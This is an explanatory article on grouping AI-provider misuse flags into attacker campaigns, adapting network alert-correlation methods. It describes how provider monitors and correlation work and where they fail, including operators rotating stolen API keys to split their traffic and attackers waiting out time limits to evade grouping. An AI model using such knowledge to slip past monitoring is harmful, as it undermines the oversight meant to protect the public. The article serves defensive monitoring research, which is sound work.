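# Grouping misuse flags from AI models into attacker campaigns

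## Alerts, misuse flags and the case for grouping them

Companies that offer AI models to the public run automated monitors over the traffic. When a monitor detects a possible violation of the company's rules in an exchange or account, it creates a record called a flag. A single flag seldom shows who is behind the activity. Twenty flags on twenty accounts may come from twenty unrelated people or from one fraud ring. An investigator who mistakes the ring for unrelated people may close three of its accounts and leave it with the other seventeen.

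People who defend computer networks have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. Their security tools produce alerts, which are records that some activity may be an attack. Alert correlation is the automated grouping of related alerts into one suspected incident. Whether this would work on misuse flags is an open question, and the answer depends on who or what is behind the flagged activity. An operator is the person or organisation directing an activity, whatever accounts it uses. A campaign is the activity that one operator directs towards one objective over a period. Whether two flags belong to the same campaign is a matter of fact, even if nobody can show it, whereas a group is a set of flags that some method has put together and may be wrong.

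### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers and responds to attacks on them. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where nine staff look after thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. The centre's network monitor compares traffic with a set of rules and raises an alert when it finds a match. Each alert includes a time, the network addresses involved, a category and other metadata. Between 2018 and 2022 the monitor raised 115.6 million alerts, about 87,000 a day. The centre later installed a router that blocks some offending addresses automatically. The router dealt with 45% of the alerts in the later part of the period, but still left about 13,800 a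 day for people to handle.

Security operations centres usually divide this work by tier. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers: first-tier analysts sort the queue, second-tier analysts investigate what the first tier escalates, and a third tier does forensics and hunts for threats. Analysts who face many low-value alerts start to suppress whole categories or skim by severity score, which leaves gaps that a careful attacker can use.

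One break-in from the Illinois logs shows what defenders hope to gain from grouping alerts. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database username that had no password. This set off no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds. By 07:11, when an analyst cut the server off, the attack had set off 1,101 alerts for failed logins, password guessing, invalid certificates and scans. All but one of them concerned the same server, so sorting the night's alerts by machine would have grouped nearly the whole incident together.

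### One flag's path through an AI provider

Records arise differently at an AI provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main sources in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Classifiers, which are AI models, each monitor live conversations for one kind of violation. A second system summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to catch conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare internal records with outside reports.

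Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out six steps for handling misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Suppose a classifier detects an exchange in which somebody asks Claude for a script to extract passwords and access keys from thousands of Android apps. A tip from a partner could also serve as the detection. An investigator then reviews the activity to understand what the user was doing and how. The flagged exchange alone won't show whether the user is an attacker, because a security auditor might ask for much the same script. The investigator needs the rest of the account's history, and perhaps the history of other accounts.

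Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for hard-coded secrets. Anthropic suspected this person of being an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Its investigators examined several clusters of activity, each apparently with its own tools and ways of working, and concluded from the approaches and objectives that they all belonged to one operation. This is the attribution step, which the company attempts "where the evidence allows". Anthropic then banned the accounts, put in place measures to detect the same actors in future, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims.

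Grouping comes between investigation and attribution in this process, and Anthropic's six-step description covers it in the least detail. Banning an attacker removes only the accounts that someone has linked to them. Grouping also affects what a provider can claim to know about its attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. It summarised what each account had done, scored it for risk, and reported that the share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year. These figures count each account as one actor, so an operator with thirty accounts would be counted thirty times, and some of the rise could reflect a few operators with many accounts.

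Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic's figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million. The total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries where the company offers no service, so it is a poor guide to the number of campaigns, but it gives a rough idea of how much material an investigator has to search.

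### Why flags pile up

Most of what a monitor flags will be harmless even if the monitor is very good. Take an invented provider with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 100 malicious conversations. The monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 99 true flags and, out of 9,999,900 harmless conversations, about 10,000 false ones. The chance that a given flag is true follows from Bayes' rule:

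P(malicious | flag) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

So about one flag in a hundred is worth acting on. People tend to expect a far higher figure because they look at the monitor's accuracy and forget how rare misuse is. This error is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) illustrated it for intrusion detection with a medical test. If the test is 99% accurate and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

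Catching more of the malicious conversations would hardly help, because a perfect catch rate would add only one true flag a day to the invented provider's 99. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave about 100 false flags a day, so about half of all flags would be true. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems in general. At ten minutes a flag, reading the original 10,099 would take about 1,700 hours, a full day's work for about 210 people. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers of online abuse as already often overwhelmed by the volume of cases.

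Field data from network defence look worse still. Ndichu and colleagues cite the Illinois measurement, in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large centre had a link to true attacks. The underlying count is a twenty-month total of 1,114 alerts out of 14,429,534, from December 2020 to July 2022, and the share on a particular day can be very different. On most days no alerts belonged to an attack, but on the day of the database break-in 1,101 of 17,839 did, or 6%.

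The other 99.99% of alerts were not all mistakes. Yang and colleagues counted an alert as true only if the attack succeeded. They traced 27% of the alerts to failed attempts and 49% to what they call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security firm testing the network under contract. They could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed practitioners who also attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

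An AI provider would also count failed attempts as malicious. Trying to get ransomware out of a model breaks the rules even when it fails, and the provider would want to know about it. If attempts count, more than a quarter of the Illinois alerts were malicious, and the 0.01% figure is not a useful forecast for misuse flags. Harmless activity probably does trigger misuse flags as it does security alerts, and the security auditor with the Android script is an example.

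### The argument in five premises

In its product announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough. This is a reason to group misuse flags, but alert correlation can do so only if five conditions hold.

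1. Many flags come from few causes. If every flag had a cause of its own, there would be nothing to group. The Illinois logs look encouraging, since a single attack accounts for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, but that attacker was unusually noisy. The other two successful attacks in the same twenty months set off twelve alerts and one.

2. Flags with one cause share traits that unrelated flags lack. In one case that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), somebody had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Few innocent users could share that trait. Hiding behind a VPN, a service that masks a user's network address, is much weaker evidence. The Russian accounts in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, did so, and so do a great many people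 with nothing to hide.

3. This stays true when many campaigns are active at once. The Illinois centre recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years, so it rarely had two to tell apart. A provider with millions of users may have a great many campaigns running on the same afternoon, some of them by operators who use the same tools or even the same accounts.

4. The misuse that matters produces flags to group. Four of those 11 attacks raised no relevant alert. The intruders had got in through existing user accounts and then did something quiet, such as copying credentials or sending a few phishing emails, and the centre heard about it from the account owners or from other parties and tools. No method of grouping would have found them in the alert log.

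5. A group supports a better decision than its flags taken singly. The invented provider shows the attraction. An account that holds 20 harmless conversations in a day has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, but only about 1 chance in 5,000 of two or more, provided that the monitor's errors are independent of one another. They often won't be. A novelist at work on a thriller about hackers may trip the same classifier all week, and the pile of flags then reflects the subject of the book.

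Even if flags cluster neatly by cause, grouping them may not help. Students with the same homework also produce a cluster of similar requests with a single cause, and the right decision is to leave the students alone.

### Where the two settings differ

A network defender has a list of what it protects. The commercial centre studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) watches a known set of 100,000 to 200,000 addresses and records an incident only when a step of an attack on a customer's machine succeeds. A defender can therefore group alerts by victim, as with the Illinois server. An AI provider, by contrast, sees requests and accounts. If someone asks for a persuasive email written as if from a bank, the provider usually doesn't know who will receive it.

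AI agents are making exceptions more common. When a model carries out an intrusion itself, the target's name and address pass through the conversation. Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations that one Russian espionage actor had targeted, because the actor ran much of its planning and its live operations through Claude. Providers may also be better placed than network defenders to judge a user's purpose, because a request in plain words reveals more about it than the time, two addresses and category in a network alert. The advantage is smaller for scams and propaganda, where the harm happens outside the conversation.

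The lack of a victim also makes it hard to check afterwards whether a grouping was right. The Illinois analysts could take the compromised server offline, copy its disk and reconstruct what had happened. Such investigations took them 53 days on average. A provider can't examine the computer of a person who fell for a scam, and it may see only part of the operator's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes uses more than one company's models.

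Misuse flags have no machine to group by, and accounts are an unreliable substitute. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who collected exposed API keys, which customers' software uses to call a model, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' own. Grouping flags by account would split such an attack across the accounts of several innocent companies.

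The records needed to group flags may also be unavailable. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model so that it could correlate activity across time and accounts, but many customers in regulated industries objected. It then designed an arrangement that lets a business keep the data in its own cloud storage and have flags sent directly to its own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. If an attacker used keys stolen from five such businesses, each security team might see only its own small set of flags, unless the automated monitoring compares traffic across customers.

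## How alert correlation works in network defence

Network defenders have three main ways to decide that alerts belong together. They can compare the alerts' details, work out whether one attack could have prepared for another, or use computer logs to trace which events led to others. These methods need different information, and an AI provider has only some of it.

An invented example helps to compare them. One morning, the security tools at a small firm with a web server and a file server raise six alerts.

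| Alert | Time | What the tool reported | From | To | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Port scan | Address X | Web server | The attacker |
| 2 | 09:12 | Port scan | Address Y | Web server | An unrelated stranger |
| 3 | 09:30 | Attempt to exploit a flaw in the web software | Address X | Web server | The attacker |
| 4 | 09:35 | Command shell with administrator rights | Not given | Web server | The attacker |
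| 5 | 09:50 | Login with an administrator's password | Web server | File server | The attacker |
| 6 | 10:30 | Large upload | File server | Cloud storage | The firm's own backup job |

A port scan tries many of a machine's ports, the numbered channels its services listen on, to find which ones respond. A correct grouping would put alerts 1, 3, 4 and 5 together and leave 2 and 6 on their own.

### Comparing the details

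Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, set out a similarity method in 2001. It keeps a running list of groups, which they call meta alerts, and compares each new alert with every group on the list. The comparison covers only the features that both have, such as the source address, the target, the kind of attack and the time. Each feature gets a score between 0 (no match) and 1 (perfect match), and the overall similarity is a weighted average of the scores:

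SIM(X, Y) = Σⱼ Eⱼ · SIM(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) / Σⱼ Eⱼ

Here X is an existing group, Y is the new alert and j runs over the features they share. The weight Eⱼ is the expectation of similarity, which is how strongly one would expect feature j to match if the two were related, and it depends on the situation. For example, in some attacks that flood a server with connection requests, the attacker forges the source address, so a mismatch in that address means little and its weight should be low.

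Each feature is scored differently. Two source addresses in the same subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses, score high even if they aren't identical. For lists, such as the ports that a scan tried, the score is generally the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one. The time score drops to 0.5 after an hour. For kinds of attack, Valdes and Skinner drew up a table of scores by their own judgement. A probe followed by a privilege violation scores 0.6, while the reverse order scores 0.2, because an exploit is more likely to follow a probe than to precede one.

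The defender can also set a minimum for any feature. If a shared feature scores below its minimum, the overall similarity is zero. A new alert joins the most similar group if the similarity is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise starts a new group.

Suppose the invented firm sets expectations of 0.8 for the source, 0.6 for the target, 0.4 for the kind of attack and 0.2 for the time, with no minimums and a threshold of 0.7. Alert 1 starts the first group. Alert 2 has the same target, kind and approximate time but a different source, so it scores (0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2.0 = 0.60 and starts a second group. Alert 3 comes from the same address as alert 1. With a score of 0.6 for an exploit after a scan, its similarity to the first group is

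(0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) / 2.0 = 0.92

and it joins.

Alert 4 comes from a tool that runs on the web server and reports no source address, so both sums leave out the source. If a shell after an exploit scores 0.8 for kind, the alert's similarity to the attacker's group is 1.12 / 1.2 = 0.93. That is the correct group, but the alert's similarity to the stranger's scan is only slightly lower, at 0.87, and also well above the threshold. The two scores are close because the source address is the only feature that would have distinguished the attacker from the stranger.

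Alert 5 is wrongly left out of the first group. Its source is the web server and its target is the file server, and neither matches the group's. Even with 0.6 for kind, it scores only 0.22 and starts a new group. Valdes and Skinner anticipated this case. Once an attacker seems to have taken full control of a machine, their method adds that machine to the group's list of attacker addresses. The source then matches and the similarity rises to 0.62, which is still too low. If the firm also lowers the expectation that targets match from 0.6 to 0.2, on the grounds that an intruder who has taken one machine will move on to another, the similarity rises to 0.78 and alert 5 joins the group. These adjustments require someone to foresee the situation and choose the numbers.

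Alert 6 shares no address in the right position with any earlier alert, so it stays alone. With the original settings, the method groups every alert correctly except alert 5.

Valdes and Skinner run the formula several times with different settings. They first require alerts to match closely on the sensor, the kind of attack and the addresses, which groups repeated alerts from one tool about one attack. They then drop the requirement that the alerts come from the same sensor, so that alerts from several tools about one incident are grouped together. Finally, they relax the requirement on the kind of attack, so that a scan can be grouped with the exploit that followed it. In a simulated attack on an electronic commerce site, the sensors produced more than 1,000 alerts in about 15 minutes, most of them about permitted file transfers. The first run alone reduced these to about sixty.

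Valdes and Skinner reduced 4,439 alerts from three weeks of live traffic to 604 groups, a cut of 86%. Their summary gives a reduction of only a half to two-thirds for live use, and they don't explain the difference. One of the groups was a six-day scan that tried a few ports at a time on eleven machines, from two addresses in the same subnet. The method combined ten pieces of the scan, each of which would have looked like a trivial probe to an analyst who saw it alone. The formula treated the two addresses as similar because they shared a subnet, but nobody confirmed that they belonged to the same person.

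The method relies on addresses that stay with their owners long enough to be useful. An AI provider sees the addresses from which users connect, but a VPN hides them, and the hacktivist who rotated between stolen API keys would have looked like several different customers. The formula could also compare other features, such as payment details, email addresses, working hours or the wording of requests, and a provider has far more text to compare than a network sensor does. But the provider would still have to decide how strongly to expect each feature to match, without the experience that network defenders used to judge when a source address matters.

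### Linking known steps

Similarity failed on alert 5 because successive steps of an attack don't have to look alike. A scan and a stolen password have little in common except that one can lead to the other. A second family of methods uses knowledge of which steps can lead to others. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues) describes several systems from the early 2000s that link two alerts when the result of an earlier attack matches a condition that a later one needs.

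Such a system starts from a catalogue of attack types. For each type, an expert writes down what must be true for the attack to succeed (its prerequisite) and what may be true afterwards (its consequence). A classic example is a buffer overflow attack on sadmind, a remote administration service. The attack feeds the program more data than it has room for. The prerequisite is that the machine exists and runs a vulnerable version of sadmind. The consequence is that the attacker may gain full control of the machine.

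When an alert comes in, the system fills in the entry with the address of the machine concerned. P(b) is the set of conditions that make up the prerequisite of alert b, and C(a) is the set of possible consequences of alert a. Alert a prepares for alert b if some consequences in C(a) together imply a condition p in P(b) and are all dated before p. In that case, the system draws an arrow from a to b. Alerts connected by arrows form one group.

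This rule requires alert a to supply only one of the conditions that b needs. An attacker might learn the rest by talking to an employee or through a step that the sensors missed, and a rule that required every condition would then miss the link. A consequence of a also only has to be possible, because a network sensor often can't detect whether an attack worked, and an attacker running a script will go on to the next step either way.

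The invented firm's catalogue has five entries. A port scan may reveal a vulnerable service on a machine. An exploit requires a vulnerable service and may let the attacker run commands on that machine. An administrator shell requires the ability to run commands and may give control of the machine, including any passwords stored on it. A login from one machine to another requires control of the first and may give access to the second. A large upload requires access to the machine that sends it.

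With these entries, alert 3 prepares for alert 4, and alert 4 prepares for alert 5, the link that similarity missed. But alerts 1 and 2 both prepare for alert 3, because either scan could have revealed the flaw that alert 3 exploits and the rule has no condition about who ran the scan. Alert 5 gives access to the file server, so it prepares for alert 6, the backup. All six alerts end up in one group, which contains the whole attack but also a scan by someone unrelated to the attack and a harmless routine backup.

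A defender could tighten the catalogue, for example by requiring the scan and the exploit to share a source, but the system would then miss an attacker who scans from one address and attacks from another. Valeur and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these systems can discard any alert they fail to link, which makes sense only if real attacks set off more than one alert and most alerts in the stream are relevant. They found that neither experiments nor rigorous analysis had supported that assumption. One of the three successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could trace in the Illinois alerts set off only one alert, which such a system would have discarded.

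Somebody must also write and maintain the catalogue by hand. Some researchers tried to generate the linking rules automatically, but Valeur and colleagues warn that this could link alerts that are close only by chance. They found no published test of the effectiveness of JIGSAW, an early system in this family.

A provider could reuse much of the existing catalogue for intrusions carried out by an AI agent, because the scan, the exploit and the stolen password may all pass through the model in roughly the order a network defender would expect. For scams and propaganda, the provider would have to write most of the entries itself, and many would contain little. For example, someone who asks for a persuasive fake letter from a bank also needs a list of victims, a way to send the letter and an account to receive the money, but none of these has to come from an earlier request to the same model.

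### Tracing causes through system logs

The newest of the three families relies on the records that an operating system keeps of its own activity, and hardly at all on the alerts' contents. These records cover which program started which other program, which files each one read and wrote, and which network connections it opened. Researchers turn them into a provenance graph, in which the programs, files and connections are points and the events between them are arrows that follow the direction of influence. Starting from an alert, an investigator can follow the arrows backwards to find how the attacker got in, and forwards to find what the attacker touched.

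At the invented firm, the investigator might begin with alert 5, the login on the file server, which came over a connection from the web server. A command shell had opened that connection, the web server's own program had started the shell, and that program had received data from address X just beforehand. Alerts 3, 4 and 5 all lie on this path, so the investigator can link them without judging how alike they look or consulting a catalogue of attacks.

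The logs don't record which input led to which action. Say the web server's program has been running since midnight and has accepted 5,000 connections by half past nine. The log shows that it received data over each of them and later started a shell. To be safe, the investigator has to treat all 5,000 connections as possible causes of the shell, including both scans and every customer who looked at the firm's website.

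Following the arrows forwards has the same effect. One file on the file server changes during the attacker's login. The backup program reads that file along with 200,000 others and uploads them all, so alert 6 and the entire archive depend on the attacker. Researchers call this dependency explosion. If every event has ten possible causes, going back four steps gives up to 10,000 paths, and going back eight gives up to 100 million. A real attack that stays dormant for a few weeks can lie many more than eight steps back.

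Every practical system therefore cuts the graph down. One way is to record activity in finer units, so that the work on one web request stays separate from the work on the next. Another is to give little weight to daily events such as backups. A third is to replace a cluster of closely connected programs with a short summary. Ndichu and colleagues list two examples. NoDoze (2019) removed more than 99% of the graph in tests on made-up attack scenarios, with a precision of 0.91, so about nine in ten of the items it picked out were right. DEPCOMM (2022) used summaries and removed 97.5% without detecting fewer attacks. Ndichu and colleagues add that summaries can hide rare attack paths, which may be the important ones.

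Suppose the firm uses finer units and ignores routine jobs. The graph now links alerts 3, 4 and 5 and correctly drops 2 and 6. It also drops alert 1, the attacker's scan, even though the scan led to the exploit. The graph misses this connection because the attacker read the scan results and decided what to do next on a computer elsewhere, and the firm has no logs of that computer.

The method also needs logs from every machine along the path. Coverage is often incomplete, operating systems and applications record different things, and recording uses computing power. Ndichu and colleagues report that WATSON, a 2021 system that turns low-level logs into descriptions of behaviour, used 7% to 8% of each machine's processor.

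While an AI provider retains the data, it has every message in a conversation, and when a model works as an agent, it may also have the commands the agent ran and their results. The provider could use these logs to reconstruct an attack in detail within a single session. It would still face a smaller version of dependency explosion, because an agent that has read a hundred documents before writing a program might have drawn on any of them.

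Between sessions, the provider has the same problem as the firm with the missing scan. If an operator copies code from one account and pastes it into another, the copying happens on the operator's own computer, where the provider can't see it. The provider sees only the same code in both accounts and has to link them by similarity. If the operator rewrites the code in between, the two versions may be too different to link.

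### The same six alerts, three answers

| Method | Groups it forms | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 1, 3, 4, 5 / 2 / 6 | None |
| Similarity, original settings | 1, 3, 4 / 2 / 5 / 6 | Splits off alert 5 |
| Known attack steps | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Adds alerts 2 and 6 |
| Provenance graph, cut down | 3, 4, 5 / 1 / 2 / 6 | Splits off alert 1 |

All three methods put alerts 3 and 4 together, but they disagree about almost everything else. The catalogue merges too much, while the other two each miss a different part of the attack. Joining the overlapping groups from the similarity and graph results gives the correct group of 1, 3, 4 and 5. The example is invented, and this combination could fail on a different set of alerts, but it illustrates why researchers have tried to combine methods. Ning, Xu and colleagues did so in *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary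 Alert Correlation Methods*, after concluding that none of the existing methods clearly dominated the others.

Ning and colleagues also found that all these methods perform poorly when the underlying sensors miss critical attacks. Deleting alert 3 from the example shows how. Under the similarity method, alert 4 now scores 0.87 with both the attacker's scan and the stranger's, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Under the catalogue method, no remaining alert connects a scan to an administrator shell, so the chain breaks there and leaves 4, 5 and 6, with the harmless backup still attached. The provenance graph is affected least because the system log still contains the connection from address X, even though no tool raised an alert about it. An investigator who finds that address can look it up and recover alert 1.

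This is a reason for AI providers to keep the underlying conversations as well as the flags. A classifier will sometimes miss the one exchange that connects two flagged ones, and a provider that has kept only the flags will have no record of the connection.

### From raw alerts to one report

Working systems use several methods in sequence. In 2004, Valeur and colleagues built a ten-step pipeline and measured what each step contributed, while others had usually tested their tools only as a whole. Their example is an attack on a Linux machine that runs the Apache web server. The attacker scans the machine, breaks in through a flaw in Apache, and runs a second exploit twice before gaining administrator rights. Meanwhile, an unrelated worm tries an attack that works only on Microsoft's web server. Four sensors raise a total of seven alerts.

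The pipeline first normalises the alerts. Sensors from different makers use different names for the same attack, so this step gives the two reports of the scan the same name. A related step fills in missing details, such as which machine a sensor runs on. Neither step reduces the number of alerts, but later steps fail without them. In a test on recorded attacks from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the complete pipeline found six multi-stage attacks, but it found none without the filled-in details.

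The pipeline then fuses duplicates. It merges two alerts if different sensors raised them within two seconds of each other and every detail they share, apart from the times, is the same. The two scan alerts become one. Fusion helps more when more sensors watch the same traffic. It removed 28% of alerts in recordings from a hacking contest where two sensors saw most of the traffic, and none where there was only one sensor.

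The next step, verification, checks whether an attack could have worked. The worm's target runs Apache on Linux, so the pipeline marks that alert as irrelevant and excludes it from further grouping. Valeur and colleagues did this by running a vulnerability scanner against the victim as soon as an alert came in. They tested it for ten days on two honeypots, machines they had put on the internet as bait. The Linux honeypot drew 185,185 alerts, and verification marked 97.3% of them as unsuccessful. The Windows honeypot drew 74,935 alerts, and verification marked 96.5% as unsuccessful. These reductions are large, but the researchers owned both machines and could scan them whenever they liked.

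After verification, the pipeline reconstructs the attack. It first merges alerts that have the same source and target and occur within 120 seconds of each other. This groups the scan with the break-in, and the two attempts at the second exploit with each other. It then connects network alerts with alerts from the machine itself by checking which program listens on the attacked port. Here it finds Apache on port 80 and adds the alert from Apache's own logs. Another step looks for one source attacking many machines or many sources attacking one. Finally, the pipeline joins the larger pieces using a small set of known patterns, such as a scan followed by a break-in and then a gain in privileges on the same machine, or a chain of break-ins in which each victim becomes the next attacker.

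The last steps check which services the attack may have disrupted and set a priority. They use a database in which the owner has recorded how important each service is and which other services it depends on. In the example, the web server is important, so the administrator receives a single high-priority report covering all of the seven original alerts except the one from the worm.

A patient attacker can evade the pipeline by waiting out its time limits. The pattern of scan, break-in and privilege gain lapses if twenty minutes pass without another related alert. At the invented firm, the attacker scanned the server at 09:00 and exploited it at 09:30, so the pattern would have lapsed if the stranger had not scanned the same server at 09:12. That scan restarted the twenty-minute limit, and the exploit came eighteen minutes later. The pipeline therefore links the attacker's scan to the exploit,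 but it also counts the stranger's scan as part of the attack. Such accidents would be common with many attackers active at once.

The reductions in alerts that Valeur and colleagues measured varied widely between datasets. In a student contest to break into a simulated payroll system, some participants guessed passwords by brute force, and merging alerts with the same source and target cut the total by 99%. On data from a working US Air Force research network, the pipeline found no attacks with multiple stages, although the researchers thought there were probably many. This was apparently because an error in exporting the alerts had left out the addresses of the machines that the attackers had scanned.

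An AI provider could easily copy parts of this process. It controls its own monitors, so it can give their flags a common format and merge the results when several classifiers flag the same exchange. Verification is much harder because it depends on knowing the network, and a provider seldom knows its users' targets and has no permission to scan them. It would also lack the network owner's database for setting priorities, so it would have to rank groups of flags by the harm they might do.

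### Field evidence

A drop in the number of alerts shows that a method has merged some of them, but not that the merged alerts belonged together. Valeur and colleagues report that none of their seven data sets came with an answer key detailed enough to check every step. They checked the output by hand instead and found it consistent with the written descriptions of the attacks, where these existed. The Air Force recording was the only data set from a normal working network, and as far as they knew it contained no successful attack.

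Two decades later, there was much more research, but it had the same weakness. In a May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues narrowed 1,842 records on the use of AI to screen security alerts, most of them published since 2015, to 119, and treated 87 of those as core studies. Thirty of the 87 concern correlation, more than any other stage. They graded each core study by the setting of its evidence. The top grade is for tests in real operations, the second for public benchmarks or simulations with explicit threats, and the third for very limited data or no measurements. All eleven correlation studies they present as representative have the second grade. No second person graded each study independently, but the pattern is too uniform for a few disputed grades to change it.

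Most of the eleven use recordings of staged attacks from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Scores on these recordings are high. KAIROS (2024) builds a provenance graph of whole systems and finds suspicious activity with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between points. Its AUC is 0.99, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen malicious item above a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. According to the survey, the large amount of computing power it needs limits its use in real time. R-CAID (2024) adds information about the root cause of each event, which makes it harder for an attacker to blend in by imitating normal behaviour. Its AUC is also 0.99, or 0.94 when the attacker actively tries to evade it.

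Most scores like these measure how well a system tells malicious activity from harmless activity, not how well it correlates alerts. A system can score well while mixing up two attackers. When attacks are rare, most of a high-scoring system's flags can also be false alarms. ShadeWatcher (2022), another of the eleven, detected 96% of malicious items and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. If one item in 10,000 were malicious, only about 9% of the items it flagged would be malicious.

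Ndichu and colleagues found that only a minority of studies of such graph networks report delays, memory use or analyst time saved under realistic loads. They recommend that future studies measure how completely and accurately a system reconstructs incidents, and compare it with a simple method of grouping alerts. The comparison matters because a simple method can be hard to beat. In the Illinois break-in, for example, it would have been hard to improve on sorting the alerts by machine.

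The survey's best field evidence for any kind of grouping comes from DeepCASE (2022), which the survey lists under filtering. DeepCASE uses a neural network to work out which earlier events help to explain a given one. It then clusters sequences with similar explanations, so an analyst can judge a whole cluster at once instead of each alert in it. In a test that included data from a real enterprise, this reduced the analysts' workload by about 90%, and the system underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. But it considers only one feature of each event, needs a history to learn from before it becomes useful, and might be vulnerable to an attacker who plants misleading events.

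DeepCASE also groups similar behaviour, whereas some other methods try to reconstruct an attack. It would put two unconnected attackers in one cluster if they used the same tool in the same way. That does no harm when an analyst is deciding how dangerous a pattern is, and it saves reviewing the same pattern twice. But it would be a merge error, putting two campaigns into one group, if an AI provider were deciding which accounts belong to one operator.

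## What counts as one cause

Two unconnected attackers who use the same tool will set off similar flags, and the tool is in a sense the cause of both sets. Whether many flags come from few causes, as premise 1 requires, therefore depends on what counts as a cause. The best-known evidence from network defence supports the premise in a broad sense of "cause" that includes faulty equipment as well as attackers.

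### Root causes in network alarms

Around 2001, a service division of IBM asked the company's researchers for help with an overload of alarms. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch proposed that analysts find and remove the root causes of alarms. A root cause is the reason an alarm occurs, such as an attack, a badly configured machine, or a harmless program with unusual traffic. In *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis*, Julisch (2003) reported that a small number of root causes account for about 90% of alarms, so removing those few would spare analysts most of their work.

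Julisch grouped similar alarms to find likely root causes. He measured similarity with generalisation hierarchies, which are trees that someone draws up for each attribute of an alarm. In a tree for time, Monday belongs to "workday", and "workday" belongs to "any day". In a tree for addresses, a machine might belong to "web server", then to "public-facing machine" and then to "any address". Two values are more similar if they reach a shared label in fewer steps. The patent *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, which Julisch filed with Marc Dacier, describes the procedure.

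Take an invented log of six alarms about port scans.

| Alarm | From | Target | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine M | Web server 1 | Monday |
| 2 | Machine M | Web server 2 | Tuesday |
| 3 | Machine M | Web server 1 | Wednesday |
| 4 | Machine M | Web server 2 | Thursday |
| 5 | Address X | Web server 1 | Saturday |
| 6 | Address Y | Mail server | Sunday |

The administrator sets a minimum group size, here four. The program looks for a description that fits at least four alarms and is as specific as possible. For a set S of alarms, let c be the most specific description that covers them all. The spread of the set is

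Δ(S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ d(a, c)

where the sum runs over the alarms a in S, and d(a, c) is the number of steps up the trees from a to c, added over all attributes. A small spread means that the alarms are much alike. Finding the set with the smallest spread is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large input, so Julisch used a shortcut.

The program first counts how often the most common value of each attribute occurs. Machine M occurs four times, web server 1 three times and each day only once. No four alarms share a target or a day, so the program has to make both attributes more general. Suppose it starts with the day and replaces every date with "workday" or "weekend". Alarms 1 and 3 now match, as do 2 and 4, but a group needs four alarms. The program then generalizes the targets by one level, and alarms 1 to 4 all become "machine M,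 web server, workday". It stops and reports this one line with a count of four. It has generalized each alarm's target by one step and its day by one step, so the spread is 2.

An administrator who reads that line would check machine M and might find a program that tests every workday whether the web servers are running. Alarms 5 and 6 stay ungrouped. According to the patent, a stealthy attack that triggers fewer alarms than the minimum forms no group. Julisch aimed to clear away most of the alarms so that people could search the rest for attacks.

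In one month of real data from a commercial system, the thirteen largest groups covered 95% of the 156,380 alarms, leaving about 7,800, or 260 a day. A person still has to work out the cause of each group. Vague descriptions can easily reach high coverage, since "any address, any day" covers everything. A better test is whether acting on the groups prevents later alarms. Julisch found that filters based on such groups could remove up to 70% of future alarms, so many of the causes were real and lasted for some time.

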